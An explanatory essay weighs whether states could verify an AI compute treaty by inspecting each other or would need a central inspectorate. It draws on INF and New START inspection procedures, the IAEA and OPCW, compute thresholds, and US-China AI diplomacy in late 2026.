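# Could states verify an AI treaty by inspecting each other, without a central inspectorate?

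## What is being compared, and where AI agreements stand

Parties to a treaty that limits a weapon or a technology need a way to find out whether the others are complying. States have used two main arrangements. In reciprocal verification, the parties inspect and monitor each other with their own staff and equipment, as the United States and Russia did under New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. A central inspectorate is a standing international body with its own inspectors and a treaty right of access, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Most proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence aim to limit the computing power behind advanced AI or the training of the most capable models, but no such treaty exists.

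Much of the interest in this question comes from timing. Two rivals could in principle begin inspecting each other soon after signing, whereas an agency first needs a budget, staff, agreed procedures and enough member states to create it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987 and had inspectors working in each other's countries by July 1988. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its inspectors made their first visits in mid-1997. This comparison somewhat overstates the agency's disadvantage, because part of the delay came from waiting for the 65 ratifications the convention needed to take effect, and the INF Treaty had itself taken years to negotiate. But a few years is a long time in AI, where capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months, according to *How Should We "Inspect"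 Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which grew out of an April 2026 research sprint on arms control data.

### Who watches, who judges, who responds

People often use "verification" loosely for three separate jobs. Monitoring is collecting data, verification in the strict sense is judging whether the data show compliance, and enforcement is what the other parties do about a breach. Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size without notifying the other parties. Reading a data centre's power meters or counting its chips is monitoring. Deciding whether the data fit what the owner declared or point to a hidden project is verification. If they point to a hidden project, enforcement could mean protesting, cutting off chip supplies or leaving the treaty.

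Under reciprocal verification, each state gathers its own data about the other, draws its own conclusion and chooses its own response, without a third party. A central inspectorate takes over much of the monitoring and verification. Its inspectors record what they find, and the organisation reports whether the findings fit the state's obligations. Governments usually still have a say in that judgement, because their representatives sit on the organisation's governing board. They also keep nearly all of the enforcement, since an inspectorate can refer a case to its members or to the UN Security Council but has no troops or customs service of its own. The choice between the two arrangements therefore mostly determines who collects the data and whose interpretation counts, and has much less effect on what happens to a violator.

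States can still monitor each other directly when there is an inspectorate. Arms controllers use the term national technical means for the satellites, sensors and other intelligence a state uses to monitor another state's compliance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect that states would also do some of the monitoring of AI themselves, and mention power use, the tracking of chips and the interfaces customers use to reach cloud computing services.

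The same paper distinguishes three models of inspector, based on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In the party-on-party model, the most common in the database, states inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while inspectors from the other side did the same at a plant in Utah. In the agreement-established model, the treaty creates a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In the delegated model, the parties give the task to an existing organisation, as when they asked the IAEA, founded in 1957, to check compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

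Party-on-party inspection is another term for reciprocal verification. The other two models, delegating to an existing organisation and founding a new one, both rely on a central inspectorate, and the difference between them matters mainly at the start. Delegation spares the parties the work of founding an organisation, but its staff will have been trained for a different job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against adding AI to the IAEA's duties and favour creating a new body.

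### Reasonable assurance

No inspector of either kind can prove that nobody is cheating, so the parties have to decide how much confidence is enough. One possible standard is "reasonable assurance", a term from auditing. An accounting firm that signs off a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, which means it is highly confident after testing and sampling but does not guarantee it. The term is not an established standard in arms control treaties, whose negotiators and critics have argued over other formulas. In an AI treaty, it means well-founded confidence, short of proof, that the other parties would find a significant violation in time to respond. A violation is significant if it is large enough to change the balance of power that the treaty protects or the risk that it limits.

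The size of a violation and when it is discovered both matter. A few dozen undeclared chips in a university basement might technically violate an agreement without giving anyone an advantage. A hidden facility that could train a leading model would be more serious, and discovering it after the model is trained would help little, because a finished model is a computer file that its owner can copy to many places before anyone objects.

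### Compute, chips and thresholds

That file consists of numbers, often many billions of them, which determine how the model responds to users' input. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which computers work through a huge body of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers slightly at each step to improve the model's output. "Compute" is the processing power used to train the model and, afterwards, to run it. Most of it comes from specialised AI chips, which developers link together by the thousand in data centres. The chips differ considerably in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute.

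The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a number of operations above which special rules apply. The European Union already has one in domestic law. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A treaty could use a threshold to ban larger runs or require notice of them.

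Some rough arithmetic helps to show what such a number means on the ground. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Real training runs achieve less than that, say 40%, or 4 × 10¹⁴. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations,

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

which is about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 H100s would cross the threshold in 29 days, and one with 10,000 would need more than nine months.

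An inspector can also do the calculation in reverse, from the number of chips to the largest run they could complete. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Someone who has only counted the chips in such a building, and has seen none of the software, can conclude that nobody there will complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within the year. The count is useful even though chips work faster at lower numerical precision, which raises the ceiling, and a developer might divide one run among several buildings.

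Most treaty proposals regulate chips and leave out the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, in large part because chips are easier to monitor. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in moments and hide them on a small drive, and an inspector who reads a rival's algorithm has learned it. Chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the great majority, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Large installations are also hard to hide, since 100,000 Nvidia H100s, with cooling and networking, draw well over 100 megawatts of electricity.

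Governments already act on this reasoning without any treaty. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in the same report that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, while it tries to build up its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind. But if it catches up, foreign sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's compute, and a reliable count will depend more on access to Chinese factories and data centres.

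Counting chips doesn't show whether a state is building the AI systems that the other parties fear. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding chips is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation than finding sarin would be. Algorithms also improve, so developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. A threshold that caught only the most advanced systems when negotiators chose it may miss equally capable systems a few years later. The parties would need to revise a compute treaty regularly, whether they inspected each other or relied on a central inspectorate.

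### Diplomacy in late 2026

The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China, and it has not reached the subject of inspection. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The United States calls the forum the SI Dialogue, because the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence", while China calls it an AI dialogue.

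Neither part of the agreement includes verification. In the dialogue, officials hear only what the other side chooses to tell them. The incident channel carries only the warnings a government decides to send, so it can't reveal an incident that a government conceals. The channel is also unfinished. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. Almost two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel.

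Both governments had announced that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Bessent said on 10 November that it would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though China's public summary did not list the subject. Such an exchange would be of some use to future inspectors, who would need to agree on what a test shows. It is unclear whether the round took place as a separate meeting. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not announced a date. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and may regard that conversation as the promised exchange. The published accounts of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue and no document from one.

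Accounts differ somewhat on what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives a more general account, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, with no mention of a military pledge. Trump told the broadcaster NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these commitments came with a way to check it. The military one would be especially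 hard to verify, since an outside observer can seldom tell whether a person or a program made a decision. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The American position on a central inspectorate is plainer. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September agreement that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump repeated the objection to global regulation in Shenzhen. These objections to international authority over AI are not evidence that Washington supports reciprocal inspection, and the accounts of the autumn's meetings mention no offer by either country to let the other's inspectors into a data centre.

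On 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI with independent oversight. Independent oversight implies a body that answers to no single party, which is closer to a central inspectorate than to anything Washington and Beijing have discussed.

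## The case for states inspecting each other

The main argument for having states inspect each other under an AI treaty is that two hostile nuclear powers have already done this without independent oversight. Under the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors into each other's bases. Their later treaties on long-range weapons, START and New START, reused much of the procedure. The negotiators mostly gave inspectors questions they could answer by counting or with a tape measure, and an AI treaty would need questions of that kind too.

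### The INF Treaty, step by step

The process began when the two governments signed the treaty in December 1987 and exchanged lists of all the missiles, launchers and support equipment it covered, with the coordinates of each site. The lists are in the US State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The American list includes 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers at Greenham Common in England, for example, and the Soviet list includes nine SS-20s, the missiles that most worried NATO, at a base near Postavy in what is now Belarus.

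Each side updated its list every six months and reported changes in between. If one side moved a missile between sites, it had to notify the other within 48 hours of the end of the journey. The treaty also confined the missiles to declared places and journeys between them, which made cheating much easier to prove. An American analyst who spotted one SS-20 anywhere else had found a violation, without needing to know how many more there were.

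In the summer of 1988, inspectors checked whether the lists were accurate. For 60 days, each side could send teams of up to ten people to the other's declared sites, except the missile factories. In a speech printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Ambassador Steven Steiner, who represented the United States on the treaty's joint commission, said the Americans made 115 of these baseline visits, with 133 sites listed in the Soviet Union and allied countries. He said Soviet inspectors had 31 sites to visit.

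Each country then destroyed its missiles in front of the other's inspectors. It gave at least 30 days' notice of what it would destroy and where. The inspectors compared the missiles at the site with the notice, watched the crews follow the agreed procedure and confirmed that they had finished. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the general who ran the American inspection agency, describes taking a team to Kapustin Yar, a test range near Volgograd, where the Soviet hosts gave his inspectors complete access during the preliminary check. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

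Each side also had a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, to check that nothing had changed since the last update. The quota was 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five, or 185 for each side in all. These visits ran to a strict clock:

- At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting side announced that a team was coming and gave the inspectors' names and the airport, but not the site.
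- Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site.
- Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and related equipment from leaving it.
- Within nine hours, the host had to get the team there.
- The team then had 24 hours on the site, which the host could agree to extend by eight.

Once there, inspectors could guard the exits and look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold the smallest item they were looking for. They could examine anything smaller only from the outside. This rule protected many secrets and did little to weaken the inspections, since nothing the inspectors were looking for would fit in the spaces closed to them. If they wanted a photograph, their escort took it with an instant camera that made two prints, one for each side. At the end, the team leader wrote a factual report that included any ambiguities they could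 not clear up on the spot. The host could add comments, and both signed.

The quota left one large gap, because it covered only declared and formerly declared sites and gave neither government a right to search anywhere else. To find a secret base, each government relied on its satellites and other national technical means, which the other had promised not to obstruct.

Over 13 years the United States carried out 540 inspections and the other parties 311, by Steiner's count. (The State Department's fact sheet, published five days earlier, has 851 for the American side, but that is almost certainly the total for everyone.)

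### The factory gate

The Soviet Union also had to show that it had stopped making SS-20s. This was difficult because the plant at Votkinsk that had assembled them was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The American inspectors who lived at the gate had no right to enter the plant.

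The two missiles differed in a way that inspectors could measure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an online copy of a chapter from the American inspection agency's official history, the SS-20 had two stages, and its second stage was 2.87 metres long. The SS-25 had three stages, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long. Inspectors therefore only had to check whether the second stage of the missile in the canister was 20 centimetres shorter than an SS-25's, without having to understand the rest of the missile.

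All traffic big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave by a single gate, with one road and one railway line. Inspectors weighed and measured the vehicles and let through any that were too small or too light. If the plant said a large vehicle carried no missile, inspectors could look inside. If the plant declared a missile, they measured the canister and, once the equipment was ready, had the railcar pulled through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the second stage. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister, have the end opened and look inside.

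Those eight openings would have been a fairly weak check by themselves. Suppose 80 canisters left the plant in a year and one held an SS-20. Eight random openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If ten held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about two in three. That might be enough to deter a government from restarting production on a significant scale, but the low chance of finding a single SS-20 helps explain why the Americans wanted to X-ray every missile.

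CargoScan also caused the worst quarrel at the gate. In early 1990 the American team declared the machine ready, and the Soviet side disagreed. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets worried that X-rays might affect the solid fuel and that the images might reveal design details. On 1 March a missile came out and the two sides could not agree to scan it, so they kept it in a building at the gate for eight days. The plant then opened the canister for the Americans, who saw what looked like an SS-25, and sent the railcar off without a scan. Two more railcars left that day after only a manual inspection.

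The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the full official history, both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts spent five days on the technical objections and agreed on changes, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month. So the parties could settle a serious dispute without an outside authority, at least when both wanted the treaty to survive. But three missiles had left the plant unscanned in the meantime, and nobody could have ordered the plant to hold them.

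The United States had no factory like Votkinsk, so for reciprocity it let Soviet inspectors into a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987. The inspectors measured trucks that were very unlikely to contain anything of interest, but their presence made the bargain easier to defend in Moscow. It also set a precedent for foreign inspection of a private company, which matters for AI.

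### START and New START

START, signed in 1991, applied these methods to long-range missiles and bombers. It also made more use of unique identifiers, serial codes for individual weapons. A US Department of Defense document on START describes how inspectors could accept a closed container as holding the first stage of an SS-25 if it matched their photographs and its code belonged to a missile from Votkinsk. They could still ask to look inside. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side had a combined 15 inspections a year for routine checks of declared data and visits to suspect sites, with no more than two at any one facility.

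New START, which took effect in February 2011, had a harder counting problem. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, and a satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The two countries therefore exchanged data twice a year, including the number of missile warheads at each base. Every missile and heavy bomber also had its own identifier, and its owner sent a notification whenever it moved or changed status. The countries had exchanged over 2,300 of these notifications by May 2012, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). With the identifiers and notifications, each side could keep a running history of the other's missiles and check whether a missile its inspectors saw was in its recorded location.

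Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites that had only non-deployed ones. Both countries used all 18 in the first year. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how warheads were checked in a Type One inspection. The host declared the number of warheads on each deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it.

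Ten missiles a year is a small sample of an arsenal of several hundred. The method's strength is that the host had to commit to a number for every missile at the base before it knew which one the inspectors would choose. Any false number could be discovered, and the State Department's report counts this risk as a deterrent.

START had allowed 28 inspections a year, and some critics saw the drop to 18 under New START as a retreat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, replied that each Type One inspection achieved as much as two START inspections, so ten of them plus eight Type Two inspections were equivalent to 28 under START. The new inspections also had to cover only 35 Russian sites, while START had covered 70 sites in four countries. The equivalence depends on counting each Type One inspection as two, but even without that, New START allowed about one inspection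 a year for every two sites, compared with two for every five under START.

The two governments took questions about all this to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint committee that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It had no independent chairman and could make decisions only if both sides agreed. The INF Treaty's commission worked the same way. It met 26 times, and the parties amended their inspection rulebook 16 times as they learned what worked.

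### Why this might suit rivals

The first attraction is that governments tend to trust their own people. INF inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, and the American agency recruited officers who had commanded missile units, along with Russian linguists and former military attachés. A president who has to decide whether a rival is cheating will probably find their account more persuasive than a report from an international team that includes the rival's friends. The inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without their own government's permission, so the government also decided who else would hear of it. (Other countries may be less impressed by a report from one of the rivals, which becomes a problem when the two sides disagree in public.)

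A second attraction is that each side must grant the access it demands. Negotiators who seek entry to the other side's bases know that foreign officers could use the same clause to enter theirs, which discourages both excessive demands and petty obstruction. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters that during the first year of New START, if the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

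Reciprocity also supplies a penalty that needs nobody's approval, since a state that loses access can close its own sites. The United States did so in June 2023, after Russia suspended its part in New START. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sending notifications, having already withheld its data update, and offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied again. Russia did not return to compliance, and the same document suggests why the penalty had little effect. Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since February 2020, so it lost access that it had already stopped using.

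Reciprocal verification needs no new international agency, but it can require a national one. President Reagan had to create the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, and Harahan reports early estimates of up to 400 staff and a budget of over $120 million a year. The Soviet Defence Ministry hired a batch of young language graduates to help with the Americans at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Reciprocity mostly saves time, since no other country had to approve the American agency's budget or appointments. Its director started work on 1 February, about 40 people joined him a week later, mostly from the armed forces, and the first inspectors left for the Soviet Union five months after that.

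The last argument concerns secret intelligence, and I suspect defence ministries care about it more than about the others.

A government can choose its short-notice visits based on a satellite image or an informant's tip without telling anyone why it picked a particular base. If it gives the same tip to an international agency, it has to consider who else will read it. Inspections and intelligence also fill gaps in each other's information. With no inspections at all in 2024, the State Department still concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the New START limits. But it could not rule out a small excess of warheads, and it reported that satellites and other national means could not alone supply the information lost with the missing data and visits.

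### From missiles to AI

American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's leading AI models, so a first agreement between just those two countries might restrain much of the frontier. The INF Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Britain and France also had nuclear missiles, and for years the Soviet Union wanted those missiles counted, but the United States insisted on a strictly bilateral treaty and got one.

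A bilateral treaty can also cover sites in other countries. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, many American missiles were in Britain, Italy, West Germany and Belgium, and some Soviet ones were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. These states agreed to admit the other side's inspectors without becoming parties to the treaty. The United States and China could seek similar consent from countries where their companies own or rent large data centres. Persuading these countries would be harder than it was in 1987, because not all of them would be military allies and many of the buildings would also hold other customers' data.

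The INF sequence carries over quite naturally to a limit on computing power. The parties would declare their large data centres and the number of chips in each, visit all of them once, and then return to a few at short notice. Whether a building holds more chips than declared is a narrow question, like the length of a missile's second stage. The missile treaties don't show how an inspector could answer a broader question, such as what a model is for. Whether the technology exists to check even the narrow questions safely is a separate matter.

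Not all researchers who have studied AI verification think the choice of institution has to come first. Ben Harack and colleagues, in a 2025 report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, start by distinguishing direct from indirect verification. In direct verification, a state or an international institution examines another state's activities itself, while in indirect verification it relies on an intermediary, usually a domestic regulator. For instance, an international body might check only whether each country has written the agreed standards into its own law, much as happens in civil aviation. States could also send groups of experts to assess each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards, already do.

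Harack and colleagues expect the state doing the checking to prefer direct verification, because the information is more reliable, and the state being checked to prefer indirect verification, because it can shield its most valuable secrets. Under reciprocal verification, each state is in both positions. A government that wants to inspect its rival's data centres has to decide whether the information is worth letting the rival inspect its own, and it may settle for less access than its intelligence agencies would like.

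The Oxford report takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable. It says that one might help to manage the process and pool resources, but that some agreements may not need one. The authors see the most value in an institution when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. They also note that any such body must be open enough for its members to trust it and closed enough to keep their secrets, which is difficult. The report does not endorse reciprocal inspection, but its reasoning makes the case for an institution weakest for a simple agreement between two states, the kind that Washington and Beijing would be most likely to try first.

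### What if the two sides are unequal?

One objection is that reciprocity works best between equals, and the parties to an AI treaty may be far from equal. If one country has 200 large data centres, the other has 40, and each may make 20 inspections a year, the larger country can visit half of its rival's sites while the smaller can visit a tenth. The INF Treaty had this problem in its first year, when each side could make 20 short-notice visits but there were 31 sites on the American side and 133 on the Soviet side.

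Negotiators can correct for some of this. The INF baseline inspections covered the declared sites on both sides, however many there were, and the final totals were unequal, at 540 and 311 inspections. When INF inspections ended in 2001, monitoring continued at Votkinsk under START but not at Magna, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. An AI treaty could likewise base inspection quotas on the number of sites or the amount of compute in them.

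Weak intelligence-gathering is harder to correct for. A state with few satellites and poor sources gains a lot from inspections, since they may show it things its rival can already learn in other ways. But it will often have little evidence about which sites to visit, while its rival can send inspectors where the evidence points. It also gives up some protection. A country that is behind may prefer its rival to be unsure how far behind it is, and a full list of its data centres with their coordinates would help anyone planning to sabotage them. Its threat to close its sites is also weaker if the rival does not much care what is in them.

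In return, the lagging state gets to check on the country it has most reason to fear, and it might also learn how the leading state builds its largest clusters. The leading state may be more reluctant to agree for that reason. China has less access to advanced chips than the United States, but the agreement could still appeal to it if the treaty held back American training runs that China could not match anyway.

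Small countries would have more trouble with mutual inspection. After the Soviet Union broke up, six of its successor states had sites that were open to inspection under the INF Treaty. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one each, and with the other parties' agreement, they did not attend the treaty commission's meetings or take part in inspections. A small state in an AI treaty might well make the same choice, and would then depend on what the larger powers were willing to tell it.

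## The case for a central inspectorate

A small state that can't inspect its rivals has to rely on someone else's account of them. Under a central inspectorate, staff who work for all the parties give small and large states the same account. The IAEA has worked this way with nuclear material for decades, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has done so with chemicals since 1997. People who design AI treaties borrow heavily from both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that is one of the fullest designs.

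### How the IAEA checks a country

Nuclear safeguards start with declarations by the state. Every Non-Proliferation Treaty party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard text, IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control elsewhere. The state gives the agency an opening inventory and the design of each plant, then reports regularly on what material arrives, leaves and remains.

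Inspectors check these reports much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 40,000 kg of uranium, receives 300,000 kg and ships 295,000 kg. It should have 45,000 kg left. If inspectors measure 44,900 kg, 100 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may be innocent, because an error of just 0.1% in weighing the year's receipts would come to 300 kg. The agency's analysts therefore test whether measurement error could explain the gap. But the same error could also hide a theft of 100 kg, so accounting alone is not enough to rule out theft.

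Seals and cameras cover part of the gap between visits. Inspectors close containers with seals that show tampering, and cameras record activity in storage halls. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors in place, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Some of this equipment sends data straight to the agency. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the reliability of its surveillance and monitoring systems above 99.9%, and credits them with keeping track of material in Ukraine when inspectors had trouble reaching it.

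Accounting would be easier for AI chips, which come in whole numbers and carry serial codes. If a data centre keeps honest books, the equation should balance exactly. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. One equivalent is a "hardware inventory report" that would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI, but rates this tool as hard to introduce now because it would require a central body with the power to demand the lists and keep them confidential.

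The agency originally spent most of its effort on what states had declared, and a government could hide a second programme. In response, the agency's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and certain research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another visit. They can swab surfaces and have a laboratory look for particles of enriched uranium. Training an AI model leaves no such particles, so an AI agency would lack one of the IAEA's best tools. The protocol is voluntary, and 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force by mid-2025.

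The agency then evaluates the state as a whole. Its analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results and with outside information, such as satellite images, trade records, news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. A team also identifies the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb and estimates whether each would take up to two years, two to five, or longer. The agency carries out more inspections on the shorter routes.

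The IAEA's conclusions vary with the evidence. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use. For 61 others that also had the Additional Protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still checking whether there was anything undeclared. The first group again had 75 states for 2025, according to an EU (2026) statement to the agency's board.

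If inspectors find a problem that the state can't explain, the Director General reports it to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board can demand that the state fix the problem. If it finds that the state has broken its agreement, it reports this to all members and to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Sometimes the Board and the Security Council receive a report at the same time, as they did with the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which is about Iran.

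The IAEA is a weaker precedent for inspecting the United States and China. As recognised nuclear powers, both chose which facilities to offer for inspection. The agency selects from those facilities, and its yearly conclusion about the two countries covers only the facilities it selected. Nearly all its experience of intrusive inspection comes from countries with less power to refuse.

### How the OPCW inspects companies

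The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to the United States, China and Russia on the same terms as to every other member, and much of what the OPCW inspects belongs to private companies. In both respects, the convention is closer to what an AI treaty would need.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also had to cover chemicals with peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol goes into ballpoint ink and can be turned into mustard gas. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The convention sorts such chemicals into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, with different thresholds for declaration and inspection. A plant that makes or uses more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year has to declare it, and above ten tonnes inspectors may visit. For phosgene, which industry makes in huge amounts, the thresholds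 are 30 and 200 tonnes. Compute thresholds in AI proposals work the same way, with a lower number that triggers reporting and a higher one that triggers stricter measures.

Each government collects declarations from its companies and passes them to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW chooses which plants to visit and gives 48 hours' notice for a plant that handles thiodiglycol and 120 hours' notice for one that makes phosgene. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 industry visits a year.

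Companies accepted this partly because of managed access, the rules that let a host shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. In a challenge inspection, where these rules go furthest, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe of a legal product. At a site with many buildings, the host may ask inspectors to pick a few to enter. But a host that keeps something closed must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

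The convention's remedy for a suspected secret site is a challenge inspection, in which any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory. Under Article IX and the annex on verification, the accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

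No citizen of the accusing or the accused state can be on the team. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land. It can dispute the site's boundary, but within 12 hours of the team's arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave, and within 108 hours it must let the inspectors in. They then have up to 84 hours inside. The Council reviews their final report, which is due within 30 days, and decides whether there was a violation.

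These deadlines suit chemicals, which leave residues that are hard to clean up in four and a half days. They would work less well for AI, because operators could delete every trace of a training run in that time and copy the finished model elsewhere. Operators would have more trouble moving 10,000 chips past inspectors at the gate, so a challenge inspection of this kind would be much better at finding undeclared hardware than at showing what it had been used for. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, more because of politics than because of the procedure itself.

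### What an agency can do that rivals can't

A central inspectorate is practical because one team can serve every member state. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, and each member could read the conclusions without sending its own inspectors. Inspected companies benefit too. A cloud provider with customers in a dozen countries would probably prefer one agency with one set of confidentiality rules to separate teams from every government that distrusts the provider's home government.

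Other states may also find a central inspectorate's findings easier to believe. If American inspectors accuse China of hiding a data centre, governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's have to ask what the United States stands to gain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The existing agencies have built some neutrality into their procedures. The IAEA, for example, can send samples to a network of 26 laboratories, including ones in the United States, Russia and China. If laboratories in rival countries find the same particles, the accused state can hardly blame the result on an enemy.

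*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reaches a similar view from the arms control record. It finds that institutional bodies play a disproportionate role in adversarial inspections, and takes this as a sign that credibility matters. The inference is plausible but not very strong, since treaty-makers may have chosen an institution for other reasons, such as the number of parties. For the near term, however, the paper recommends bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, rather than a global agency, while states lay the groundwork for something broader.

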